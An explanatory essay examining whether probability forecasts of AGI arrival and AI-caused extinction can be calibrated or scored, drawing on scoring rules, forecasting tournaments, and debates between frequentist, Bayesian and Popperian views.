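# Can forecasts of one-off AI events be calibrated?

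## What is calibration, and why is it hard to check for AGI or extinction?

A probability forecast gives an event a number between 0% and 100% before anyone knows the outcome. Weather services and bookmakers publish such forecasts every day, and anyone can check them because there are many events and the results soon follow. People who work on artificial intelligence (AI) now publish probabilities for events that can happen at most once. The two most discussed are the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely a system that does most mental work as well as people do, and human extinction caused by AI. A person's stated probability that AI will cause extinction or a comparable catastrophe is called their p(doom), and people often give it without a date or definition.

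In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, wrote on X that AI could kill all humans. Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'?* quotes his estimate: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". Others had already given similar estimates. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%, and that Elon Musk has gone as high as 20%. Hubinger at least gave a deadline, but human survival until September 2036 would not show he was wrong, because a risk a little over 10% still makes survival far more likely than extinction. If humans do go extinct by then, nobody will be left to check his forecast.

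### How forecasters keep score

People judge ordinary forecasts by a long list of resolved questions, whose outcomes are known and scored. The first thing to check is calibration, or how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives each of fifty events a 20% chance and ten happen, the forecaster is calibrated at 20%.

Calibration alone is easy to achieve. In a town where it rains on 30 days out of 100, a forecaster can say "30%" every morning and be perfectly calibrated without knowing anything about that day's weather. A better forecaster says 90% on 20 of the 100 days, and it rains on 18 of them. She says 15% on the other 80, and it rains on 12. Both forecasters are calibrated, but only the second has discrimination, which means she gives higher probabilities to the events that happen than to the events that do not.

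The Brier score reflects both qualities. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), averaged over questions. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. In the rainy town, the lazy forecaster averages 0.21 and the better one averages 0.12.

The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. With natural logarithms, a forecast of 80% for an event that happens scores −0.22, 1% scores −4.6, and 0% scores minus infinity, which no later forecasts can offset. Both scores are "proper", which means that forecasters get the best expected result by stating what they believe. They differ mainly when the forecaster gave a probability near zero to what happened. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by the blogger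 Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), describes a forecast in which Anthropic's model Claude gave a 0.05% chance to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, within a 40-day window. The proof arrived, so Claude's log score on the question is −7.6, while a forecaster at 5% would have scored −3.0. Their Brier scores are much closer, at 1.00 and 0.90.

Claude had also called any figure above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". Strictly, only a set of forecasts can be miscalibrated. An event with a true probability of 0.05% still happens on average once in 2,000 tries, and the proof could in principle have been that one time. One outcome can prove a forecast wrong only if the forecast was exactly 0% or 100%.

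One outcome can still favour one forecaster over another. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly, by dividing the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis by its probability under the rival. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) looked back at the 7% chance he had given AI of solving a major open problem in mathematics by December 2027. AI did so in 2026, and he called his forecast "woefully off". Taken alone, the result favours someone who had said 70% over Todd by a factor of ten, which is well short of refuting his forecast. His verdict is more justified than that one result suggests, because he had other misses in the same direction. For example, he had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026, and by September it had scored 94%.

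### How many outcomes a check needs

Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance to each of 30 independent events and none of them happens. If the forecaster is calibrated, the chance of that is about 4% (0.9 to the power of 30), so the result is decent evidence that the forecaster's 10% is too high. Similar evidence against a 1% forecast requires about 300 events, none of which happens (0.99 to the power of 300 is about 5%), and a one-in-a-million forecast requires about three million. As a rule of thumb, the number of events needed is three divided by the stated probability.

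That is the easy case, where the suspected error is large and none of the forecast events happen. Smaller errors take far more forecasts to detect. If events given a 10% chance really happen 12% of the time, a checker needs about 900 of them before the gap reaches two standard errors, the usual threshold for taking a difference seriously.

The independence of the questions matters as much as their number. Thirty questions about AI in the same few years all depend mostly on how fast the models improve, how much money comes in, and what governments allow. If every pair of outcomes has a correlation of only 0.2, the standard formula for correlated samples implies that 30 questions provide as much information as between four and five independent ones. A forecaster who misjudges the general pace of AI will get many of them wrong together, and a single correct guess about that pace will look like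 skill on all of them.

### Late outcomes

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022 was the largest forecasting tournament so far on threats to humanity's survival. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it with 169 participants. Some were domain experts and others were superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, mostly on questions that resolve within about a year. In its later review, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk...*, the institute could score 38 of the 172 questions. The next set resolves in 2030, and the extinction questions run to 2100.

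Other forecasts will take longer to check. In 2020, Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, opened its main AGI question, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* The question is scheduled to resolve in December 2199, although it will close sooner if such a system appears.

Forecasts of AGI change while the question is still open, but these changes don't show whether the forecasts are calibrated. Soon after the release of the language model GPT-4, The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported that the median date for AGI had moved from mid-2057 to October 2031 within a year. The median was April 2030 by February 2025. In June 2026 it was February 2033, with the middle half of the probability between March 2029 and June 2041. A weaker version of the question, whose tests include school mathematics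 and an old video game, had a median of June 2028.

Forecasters changed their minds, by decades in one case, but we can't tell from these shifts who was right. Even if AGI arrived in 2031, that would not refute the forecasters who once gave a median of 2057, because that median leaves half of the probability for earlier years.

### Disputed outcomes

AGI has no agreed definition, so people may still disagree about whether a forecast came true after its date has passed. Question writers have dealt with this in quite different ways.

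One way to define human-level AI for a forecast is to set an exam. Another Metaculus question, Anthony's *Will there be Human-machine intelligence parity before 2040?* (2016), does this. Manifold's *Human-machine intelligence parity achieved before 2030*, a copy of the question on another forecasting site, gives the terms. Over two hours, three interviewers put the same exam questions to a machine and to three graduate students in physics, mathematics and computer science. The Metaculus forecast was 96% in 2024 and still 96% in November 2025, when the question had 2,800 forecasters. That figure is a forecast about this exam, though it looks like near-certainty about human-level AI in general.

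The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor discussed this question in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), an essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology. They agreed with the 96% but thought the definition was "so watered down that it doesn't mean much for policy", because they had learned little from exam results about whether AI could replace workers. A forecast can therefore be well defined and probably correct without addressing what its readers care about.

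The main Metaculus question requires more. According to Longterm Wiki, a system must pass a hard Turing test (a conversation in which judges try to tell it from a person), reach set scores on a collection of academic tests and a set of programming problems, and assemble a scale model of a Ferrari or something equivalent. An AI that proved the Riemann hypothesis would not count as general until some version of it could also assemble the model. Whether or not the definition should include physical skill, the median of 2033 is partly a forecast about robotics.

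In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel of experts and superforecasters about AGI, using a definition that leaves out robotics. The system must be on sale, outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. AGI counts as having arrived when more than half of the panel's members agree that it has. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100 and, if it does, a median year of 2050. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047. Multiplying the experts' two medians gives a chance of roughly 40% by 2050. Metaculus users gave a median year of 2033 for AGI under their own definition. They may disagree with the experts less than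 the 17-year gap suggests, because the two groups are forecasting different events.

The XPT organisers made one person the judge of whether AGI exists. They asked participants to estimate the chance that by 2030 the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential book on superintelligent AI, would affirm that it does. Superforecasters said 1% and domain experts 9%. The main advantage of this rule is that it will produce an answer. However, participants had to forecast how strictly Bostrom uses the term and whether he will commit himself, as well as how AI will develop. The answer may also be weak evidence about which group forecast better, because both thought a "no" very likely, and that would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only about 1.09. A "yes" would favour the experts by a factor of nine.

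Some forecasters don't define the event they are predicting. The investor Nathan Benaich ended the predictions in his *State of AI Report 2026* with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 prediction be scored?"), pointed out that Benaich grades his own predictions strictly every year. Of his ten predictions from the year before, he counted two as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. But he has given no standard for grading "AGI 2027".

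People would hardly argue over whether extinction had occurred, but p(doom) often covers more than extinction. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gave this as a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades. The institute specialises in careful forecasting questions, so newspaper readers are likely to confuse the two claims as well. The difference matters because a future in which a few companies rule the world through AI, with everyone alive, might count as things going "really, really badly" but not as extinction.

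### Outcomes nobody can score

Extinction forecasts are hard to check because the only evidence anyone will ever see is survival, which almost every forecaster expects in any given year. Waiting longer or wording the question better can't fix this.

Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 10%, and another puts it at 0.38%, the superforecasters' median in the XPT. Assume that each treats the risk as a constant yearly chance over the 74 years from the end of 2026. The first then gives humanity a 98.6% chance of surviving the next ten years, and the second gives it 99.95%. If humanity survives those ten years, the likelihood ratio is about 1.014 in favour of the second. Somebody who had thought the two forecasters equally credible would then favour the second by 50.3% to 49.7%.

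Waiting longer barely helps, because the ratio is still only 1.11 if humanity reaches 2100 intact. Hubinger's shorter deadline allows an earlier test, but the evidence would be no stronger. A flat 10% forecast for the decade, compared with the same optimist's forecast, also gives a ratio of about 1.11 if the decade passes safely.

Assuming a constant yearly risk is a simplification. Most people who worry about AI expect most of the danger to come around the time when systems become far more capable than people. On their view, years without a catastrophe before that point are even weaker evidence about the risk. Surviving for some years afterward would be stronger evidence, if people could agree that the point had passed.

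For disasters short of extinction, the forecasting record eventually corrects itself. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, imagined a world with a 2% chance of a great catastrophe each year. On average it takes 50 years for one to happen, and until then forecasters who say about 0% have the better record. If the catastrophe happens in year 50, those who said 2% move ahead, with a summed Brier score of 0.98 against 1.00 (lower is better) and an infinite advantage on the log score over anyone who said exactly 0%. After extinction, no one would be left to score the forecasts, so forecasters who say zero will have the best record for as long as anyone is alive to check it.

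The possibility of extinction also distorts forecasters' incentives. Metaculus has asked its users whether an AI catastrophe, if one occurs, would kill at least 95% of humanity, and in June 2026 they put the probability at 30%. A user who only wanted points should have given a much lower number, because points would be worthless after a disaster that large. Most users presumably answered sincerely, but the scoring system gave them no reason to.

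Observing survival would also do little to settle much larger disagreements. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by titotal, describes how the Forecasting Research Institute asked college graduates for the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 in two ways. Asked for a percentage, they gave a median of 2%. When the researchers first mentioned that the chance of being killed by lightning is 1 in 300,000, and then asked the same sample to fill in the X in "1 in X", the median was 1 in 30 million. These answers differ by a factor of 600,000, so at least one must be far off. Yet humanity's survival to 2100 would favour the lower one by a factor of only 1.02.

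### Can a record on other questions reveal the fault?

Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that extinction forecasts can't be checked by looking at how the same forecasters do on other improbable events. Such a check would be useful if the extinction question can never be scored. Extinction is a tail risk, meaning that it has a very low probability and very large consequences, and someone who habitually exaggerates tail risks might do so on other questions too.

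Forecasters F and G each answer a set of questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always states the true probability. G does too, except that G never goes below 1%, even when the true probability is one in a million. F is the better forecaster, but a 95% chance of F outscoring G would require on the order of a hundred million questions with the log score and a trillion with the Brier score. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a forecaster's systematic overestimation of tail risks is "simply empirically undetectable".

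F and G differ only on questions whose true probability is below the floor, ε, which is 0.01 here. These questions make up a fraction ε of the total. On them, F's expected advantage is on the order of ε with the log score and ε² with the Brier score, so its average advantage over all questions is on the order of ε² and ε³. Each forecaster's average score also varies by chance, and this variation shrinks only with the square root of the number of questions. Bringing it below F's advantage requires about 1/ε⁴ questions for the log score and 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score, which gives the hundred million and the trillion. These estimates leave out constant factors. Including them raises the figures to about two billion for the log score and two trillion for the Brier score.

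But F and G are answering different questions, and almost all of the luck comes from one of them happening to get a more favorable set. Tournaments normally avoid this by giving everyone the same questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* makes the general point that a hit rate means little until it is compared with other forecasters' results. If F and G answer identical questions, they score the same on the 99% where they agree, so the luck on those questions cancels exactly when their scores are compared.

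The recalculation for this case is not in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. With the log score, F's average advantage per question is ε²/4, and the variance of the difference between the two scores is also about ε²/4. For a 95% chance that F leads, the expected lead must be z = 1.645 standard deviations above zero, which gives

N ≈ 4z²/ε² ≈ 108,000 questions.

With the Brier score, the average advantage is ε³/3 and the variance is about ε⁴/3, so N ≈ 3z²/ε², or about 81,000. The large gap between the two scoring rules disappears, and the Brier score does slightly better. Of the 108,000 questions, only the 1,080 or so with a true probability below 1% contribute to the advantage. An organiser could drop the rest and run a tournament with about a thousand questions. Only about five of those events would happen, so the 95% figure is approximate.

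So "undetectable" is too strong as a general claim. By the rule of thumb above, about 300 independent questions are enough to expose a forecaster who says 1% when the real probability is one in a million. Forecasting a thousand unlikely events would be a large project, but one can imagine doing it for earthquakes, company failures or election upsets.

This check is out of reach for AI. It would require many independent, resolved questions with true probabilities below 1%, and the XPT has so far produced only 38 resolved questions across all subjects. Scott Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. A program could presumably answer 100,000 questions at modest cost, but we would still lack the outcomes needed to score its answers. Alexander adds that researchers don't yet know how this performance declines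 on less ordinary questions, such as those about AI progress. Earlier in 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a short list of famous open problems in mathematics, by the end of the year.

Underestimating a risk, by contrast, is much easier to catch if the event occurs, since a single event forecast at 0% permanently ruins a log score. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that this leads unsure forecasters to give higher numbers. A forecaster who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 10%, 0.1% or 0.001% gets the best expected score under a proper scoring rule by reporting the mean, 3.4%, although the middle value is 0.1%. Reporting 3.4% is honest, and it is the right number if the 10% scenario deserves a third of the weight. But nearly all of the 3.4% comes from that scenario, and on AI extinction the forecaster will never get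 the feedback that could show whether a third was too much.

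## Does a one-off event have a probability at all?

In the thought experiment with forecasters F and G, every event had a true probability. One school of statistics denies that a one-off event has one.

### Probability as frequency

Frequentists define a probability as how often something happens in a long run of repeated cases. Richard von Mises, who gave the view its strictest form, allowed probabilities only within a "collective", an endless sequence of trials in which the frequency of each result settles at a fixed value. That value must also stay the same in any part of the sequence chosen without looking at the results in advance. An insurer can therefore talk about the death rate of a large group, but von Mises wrote that "probability of death", applied to one person, "has no meaning at all for us". On his view, the probability of human extinction from AI would be meaningless too.

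The main attraction of this view is that evidence can correct a frequency. *Not Even Wrong*, a Cosmos Institute essay against p(doom), gives the example of John Graunt, a London merchant who used parish records in 1662 to work out that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday. If he had doubled the figure, the registers would have shown the mistake. Estimates of p(doom) range from 0%, given by the investor Marc Andreessen, to 95% or more, given by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about AI, and there is no similar record that could narrow their disagreement.

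But von Mises's definition excludes too much. The philosopher Alan Hájek notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* that a million people are not an endless sequence either, so "probability of death" would be meaningless for them too. Other frequentists count only actual cases, but then a fair coin tossed only once has a probability of heads of either 0 or 1. The philosopher Karl Popper suggested that a probability is a physical tendency, and he later allowed that a single occasion could have such a tendency. AGI by 2030 could have a probability in that sense, but nobody knows how to measure the tendency without repeating the situation.

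Checking a forecaster's calibration requires many forecasts, but these can be about quite different one-off events. Dawid pointed out in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) that the check doesn't require "repeated trials under constant conditions". If a forecaster gives an election result, a ceasefire and a company failure a 20% chance each, all three forecasts can count towards checking whether the forecaster's 20% is calibrated.

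### Which class does AI extinction belong to?

Basing the probability of a single case on a frequency requires choosing a reference class, the set of past cases that supplies the frequency. Hájek's example is his own chance of living to 80. He is a man, a non-smoker and a philosophy professor, and each of these groups has a different survival rate.

For AI extinction, the candidate reference classes suggest frequencies that are much further apart. In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor list three classes that people have proposed: animal extinctions, global transformations such as the industrial revolution, and accidents that caused mass deaths. Nearly all species that ever lived have died out, so the first class suggests a frequency close to 100% over a long enough period. Humanity survived the industrial revolution and every accident so far, so the other two suggest 0%. Narayanan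 and Kapoor argue that we can't learn from any of these classes whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

They accept that this is a matter of degree. A car insurer's estimate might change by 20% depending on which past data it uses, which is tolerable. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research identified the superforecasters, has defended reference classes even for events as unusual as a Greek exit from the euro. He would compare it with failed negotiations or forced currency conversions, which are at least things governments have done before.

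Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that every major interpretation of probability has its own version of the problem, not just frequentism. This includes the Bayesian interpretation, which treats a probability as a credence, or degree of belief. A Bayesian can avoid choosing a class by allowing any consistent set of credences, but then her credences need not reflect the evidence. If she wants them to match known frequencies, she has to decide which ones. Someone who thinks of AI as one more new technology will start with a low number, while someone who thinks of it as a more intelligent species will start with a high one.

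### The Popperian objection

Vaden Masrani, a machine-learning researcher, rejects such probabilities without being a frequentist. He works on Bayesian methods and accepts them when data or simulations constrain the result, but he objects to credences that nothing constrains. He and his podcast co-host, Ben Chugg, defended this position in Doom Debates' *Is P(Doom) Meaningful?* (2024). They follow Popper, who held that knowledge grows when people make guesses and then try to refute them.

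Masrani, in *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, criticises a passage in which the philosopher Toby Ord, relying on the overall view of experts, puts the chance that AI will outperform humans at almost every task within the coming century at about one in two. Masrani imagines a rival expert who claims to have read the same literature and announces 0.00001%. In his view, the audience learns nothing from the exchange because both have given a number instead of an argument. He would have people propose possible actions, criticise them as hard as they can and choose whichever survives best. He thinks AI risk deserves action on these grounds, because his own first decision, to do nothing, did not survive criticism.

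Masrani is right that Ord's number alone should not persuade anyone. But a forecaster can publish the number as a summary of an argument, alongside the argument itself. Criticism also doesn't settle how much to do about each risk. A government dividing money between AI safety and pandemic preparedness may find that the case for each survives criticism. Masrani would then advise it to keep criticising until one option is left, but it may have to set its budget before then.

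### Credences and sure losses

Bayesians agree that their numbers describe a state of mind, but they deny that this makes the numbers arbitrary, because a rational person's credences must be consistent with one another. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed this idea in the early twentieth century using bets. Your credence in an event is the price at which you would either buy or sell a bet that pays 1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise.

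Suppose someone pays 0.20 for a bet that pays 1 if AGI arrives by 2030, and 0.90 for a bet that pays 1 if it doesn't. She has spent 1.10 and exactly one bet will pay, so she loses 0.10 whatever happens. Someone whose two prices add up to less than 1 also faces a sure loss if she sells both bets at those prices. Only prices that add up to exactly 1 avoid this. The same reasoning yields the other rules of probability. Bayesians call credences that obey all the rules coherent, and nobody can construct a sure loss against a person who holds them. The example assumes that both bets use the same definition of AGI and the same judge, which forecasters can't take for granted.

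Bets are a poor way to measure credence in extinction, because nobody could collect the winnings. During the solar eclipse of August 1999, a man in Britain placed a bet that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended. The price of such a bet doesn't reveal anyone's credence, since the money would be worthless if the bet were won. Points on Metaculus have the same problem. Some Bayesians avoid it by asking only which odds a person would consider fair.

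In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce defended coherent credences without appealing to bets. He measured how far a set of credences is from the truth, counting true statements as 1 and false ones as 0. He showed that, for any reasonable measure of distance, incoherent credences can be replaced by coherent ones that are closer to the truth however things turn out.

The bettor has credences of 0.20 that AGI will arrive by 2030 and 0.90 that it won't. Using squared distance, as in the Brier score, their total error is 1.45 if AGI arrives by then and 0.05 if it doesn't. Lowering both credences by 0.05, to 0.15 and 0.85, makes them coherent, since they now sum to 1, and reduces the errors to 1.445 and 0.045. The improvement is tiny, but it happens whether or not AGI arrives. The argument also applies to forecasts of extinction, because it doesn't require anyone to be alive to collect on a bet or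 calculate the score.

### What coherence leaves open

Credences of 0.15 for AGI by 2030 and 0.85 against are coherent, and so is the reverse. In a comment published with Dawid's paper, the statistician Joseph Kadane described a person who is certain that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and stay dry on every even-numbered one. This person is coherent but will soon be wrong. Any probability of extinction from AI can be coherent, including the superforecasters' median of 0.38% and Hubinger's figure of over 10%. Andreessen's 0% is also coherent, although Cosmos Institute calls it a "logical impossibility". It only breaks an extra rule, which some Bayesians adopt, that anything possible must have a probability above zero.

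Dawid proved that a coherent Bayesian expects to be calibrated in the long run, which seems to connect coherence with calibration. In his setup, a forecaster gives a probability each day for some event the next day, such as rain, and learns the outcome before making the next forecast. Someone then selects a set of days, such as all days with a forecast close to 30%, using only what was known before each day's outcome. If the forecaster is coherent and the set keeps growing forever, he must be certain that the share of rainy days in it will approach his average forecast for those days.

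The certainty is the forecaster's own, so the theorem doesn't show that anyone is calibrated. Kadane's man expects to be calibrated too. Dawid considered the result damaging for Bayesians because real forecasters are often miscalibrated, yet a coherent one must give this possibility zero probability. If he notices that it rains on only 20% of his "30%" days and starts to adjust his forecasts, he departs from his original credences, which already specified how he would respond to every possible record. Dawid wondered whether any coherent set of credences could correct itself, and Oakes (1985) showed that none can. Kadane was less troubled. He found it reasonable to expect to learn everything there is to learn in an infinitely distant future, and he doubted that any human could write down a full set of such credences.

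A coherent forecaster can't even expect to be calibrated on AGI and extinction, because these events don't form a long sequence with feedback. Suppose she gives each of thirty AI milestones a 50% chance of happening by 2030, but believes that either all of them will happen or none will, because they all depend on a single breakthrough. She is then certain that the observed frequency will be 0% or 100%, and that she will look badly miscalibrated even though she has made no mistake.

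### Do good forecasters' numbers behave like chances?

Coherence is a reason to accept credences as probabilities, but it doesn't make them informative. Scott Alexander offered a more practical defence of them in his 2024 Astral Codex Ten post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*.

His first argument is that ordinary language is too coarse to distinguish between small probabilities. Experts might say that people are "very unlikely" to reach Pluto by 2050, and also "very unlikely" to reach the Andromeda galaxy, though only the second would require overturning known physics. Percentages give the speaker about a hundred options, while ordinary language has perhaps four. This seems right, although numbers can mislead as well. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would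 use that label only for someone whose estimate was about a thousand times lower.

Alexander also argues that a probability doesn't have to show how much its author knows. He compares a fair coin, a coin that is biased in an unknown direction, and an unknown process whose outcomes someone has arbitrarily labelled heads and tails. The right probability of heads is 50% in all three cases. Similarly, people say "no" both to claims that scientists have tested thoroughly and to claims too odd for anyone to have tested. Anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports an answer can ask.

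Alexander's third argument matters most for calibration. Samotsvety, a team of top forecasters, might give a client a 17% chance that Joe Biden would be impeached. His impeachment could hardly be a repeated trial, but the number is still useful. Events to which the team gives a 17% chance happen about 17% of the time. Other good forecasters arrive at similar figures, and the team updates the number sensibly as news arrives. An oil trader who relied on it would do better over time than one who used some other number. Alexander sees no reason not to call it the chance of impeachment. If philosophers object to the word, he is happy to call it a "shmrobability", provided that they treat it exactly like a probability. He puts the chance that AI will destroy all humans before 2100 at 20%.

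The argument shows that some one-off events can have useful probabilities. It gives much weaker support to the 20% for AI extinction, because almost none of the properties that made the 17% useful have been shown to hold there. The team earned its record mostly on questions with near deadlines. Good judges also disagree about extinction. In the XPT, the AI experts' median for AI extinction by 2100 was 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' median, even after participants had spent months trying to persuade each other. Forecasters may update the number as news arrives, but nobody can tell whether they update it by the right amount. A trader's advantage also depends on making many trades, and extinction can happen only once.

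Alexander concedes that probabilities about AI are "more lightly held" than those about impeachment or Mars landings, but thinks a number is still the best way to express a lightly held opinion. That answer is sufficient for conversation, but Cosmos Institute objects that people also use such numbers to calculate how to spend large sums. Using a rough opinion in a calculation, such as multiplying it by eight billion lives, doesn't make it more reliable.

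### Good enough for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor object to this last step. They largely agree with Alexander that one-off events can have probabilities, and they don't mind if academics or companies forecast AI extinction. But they argue that the available numbers are too poorly grounded to justify government policy. Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) calls their essay "a simple misunderstanding of the basics of Bayesian epistemology", but that criticism overlooks how much they concede.

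They write that if they predicted an 80% chance of aliens landing on Earth within ten years, readers would ask for evidence before taking the number seriously. A good record on other subjects wouldn't help much. If an excellent election forecaster announced without evidence that aliens would land within a year, we wouldn't start preparing for them, because skill at predicting elections has little to do with aliens.

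Evidence for the probability of a one-off event could come from a reference class or from a well-tested theory. Both are available for asteroid impacts. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones, while data from nuclear tests help estimate how large an impact would cause a global catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor find nothing comparable for human extinction caused by AI. They add that a government that restricts people's freedom, for example by banning the open release of AI models, owes those people reasons they can examine, and that a good forecaster's estimate of 10% is not such a reason.

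The alien example proves less than it seems, because readers who dismiss the 80% already have a very low probability in mind, based on everything they know about aliens. Many informed people don't start from such a low probability for AI, and the forecasters do give reasons, though Narayanan and Kapoor consider them speculative. Speculative reasons are still a poor basis for burdensome restrictions, and Narayanan and Kapoor's case is strong on that narrower point.

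Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, and they recommend policies that suit "a range of possible estimates". A Metaculus employee pressed them on their own forecasts in a published reply, asking how much the risk would rise and what the range is. These questions are fair because a government that declines to act also relies on some view of the danger.

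The reply also argues for following forecasts over time. Commentators disagreed about whether Russia would launch a full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and two weeks before it did, Al Jazeera published a piece headed "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". The Metaculus forecast rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February. This is a good example of a useful probability for a one-off event, and the question was resolved within eleven weeks.

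In another of the reply's examples, a sceptic puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million and a worried person puts it at 10%. The sceptic also gives a 1% chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day, while the worried person gives it 80%. When the attack happens, the sceptic raises their estimate of extinction to one in a thousand, and the worried person raises theirs only to 10.2%. The different reactions are meant to reveal how the two see the world.

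But the sceptic's numbers are incoherent. A 1% chance of the attack, times a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction after it, already gives one in 100,000, which is ten times the total risk the sceptic started with. To keep that total, the sceptic could put the chance of extinction after the attack no higher than one in 10,000. Checking for coherence can therefore reveal a mistake in a forecast about extinction before the outcome is known, though it can't show whether the sceptic or the worried person is closer to the truth.

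### Belief and Plausibility

If a single probability doesn't show how little its author knows, experts could report more than one number. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) borrows two measures from evidence theory, a branch of mathematics. Belief is the strength of the evidence for a claim, and plausibility is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against it.

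Lohn explains Belief and Plausibility with a six-sided die. You have seen three of its faces, one with a star and two blank. Only one face certainly has a star, so your Belief in rolling a star is 1/6. Two faces certainly don't, so the Plausibility is 4/6. If you had to give a single probability, you might say 1/3, assuming that stars are as common on the hidden faces as on the visible ones. If you instead assumed that each hidden face had an even chance of having a star, you would say 5/12. You can calculate Belief and Plausibility without either assumption, and the gap between them, 3/6, is the share of faces you know nothing about.

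The same probability can therefore describe very different opinions. A 25% chance of extinction might come from an expert with a Belief of 0.25 and a Plausibility of 0.25, who claims to know everything relevant except the outcome of chance events. It might also come from an expert with a Belief of 0.001 and a Plausibility of 0.997, who has almost no evidence either way. In one study, a group of sceptics put the probability of extinction at 0.1% and a concerned group put it at 25%. Lohn shows that both groups could have the same Belief, 0.0005, and differ only about the evidence against a catastrophe. Nobody asked the groups for their Belief and Plausibility, so this is only a possibility, but if it were true, they would know to focus their debate on that evidence.

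The method also requires analysts to make choices that can greatly change the result. Lohn combines two imaginary experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If both experts assign the remainder to ignorance, their combined Belief in a catastrophe is 0.32. If they assign it to no catastrophe happening, the combined Belief drops to 0.03 or 0.04, depending on which of two standard rules the analyst uses.

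Alexander would not ask for the extra numbers. He dismisses "meta-probabilities", or probabilities about probabilities, as poorly defined outside "certain toy situations". Belief and Plausibility are not quite meta-probabilities, but the die example is a toy situation. A die has six faces, so you can count the ones you haven't seen, whereas nobody knows how many possibilities there are to count for AI extinction.

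Still, how much someone knows can matter even when it doesn't change the probability today. A coin known to be fair and a coin you know nothing about both start with a 50% chance of heads. After ten heads in a row, the fair coin's chance is still 50%, while a standard Bayesian calculation gives 11/12 for the other. Alexander can accommodate this by asking forecasters how various discoveries would change their probability, which may be easier to answer than how much they don't know.

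Lohn's proposal doesn't make forecasts easier to check. He writes that Belief and Plausibility are also "attempts to quantify the unknowable", that analysts have had less practice with them than with probabilities, and that accuracy is not the main reason to adopt them. They may well be harder to check than probabilities. If someone rolled the die 600 times and got about 400 stars, the forecast of 1/3 would be clearly wrong, but a Belief of 1/6 and a Plausibility of 4/6 would fit 400 stars as well as 100. An expert who gives extinction a Belief of 0.001 and a Plausibility of 0.997 may be describing her ignorance accurately, but almost any probability of extinction would fit within that range.

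## What do the long-range forecasts that have come due show?

Philip Tetlock's research showed that some people forecast much better than others, but he long doubted that anyone could forecast well a decade ahead. In 2015 he wrote that there was no evidence that geopolitical or economic forecasters could predict anything ten years out "beyond the excruciatingly obvious", apart from the lucky hits expected when many people make many forecasts. Luke Muehlhauser (2019) examined the basis for such claims in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy.

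Muehlhauser found little data either way on whether long-range forecasts can be accurate. Most questions in the Good Judgment Project, the tournament in which Tetlock identified the superforecasters, ran for one to six months. Tetlock's earlier project, Expert Political Judgment, included questions about the next 10 and 25 years, but only a few of the ten-year forecasts had come due when he published the results in 2005. What he called long-term forecasts mostly ran for three to five years. Experts' accuracy declined on these longer forecasts, and people sometimes cite the 2005 results to argue that it falls towards chance five years out. Muehlhauser found the decline smaller than he had assumed when he first heard that claim.

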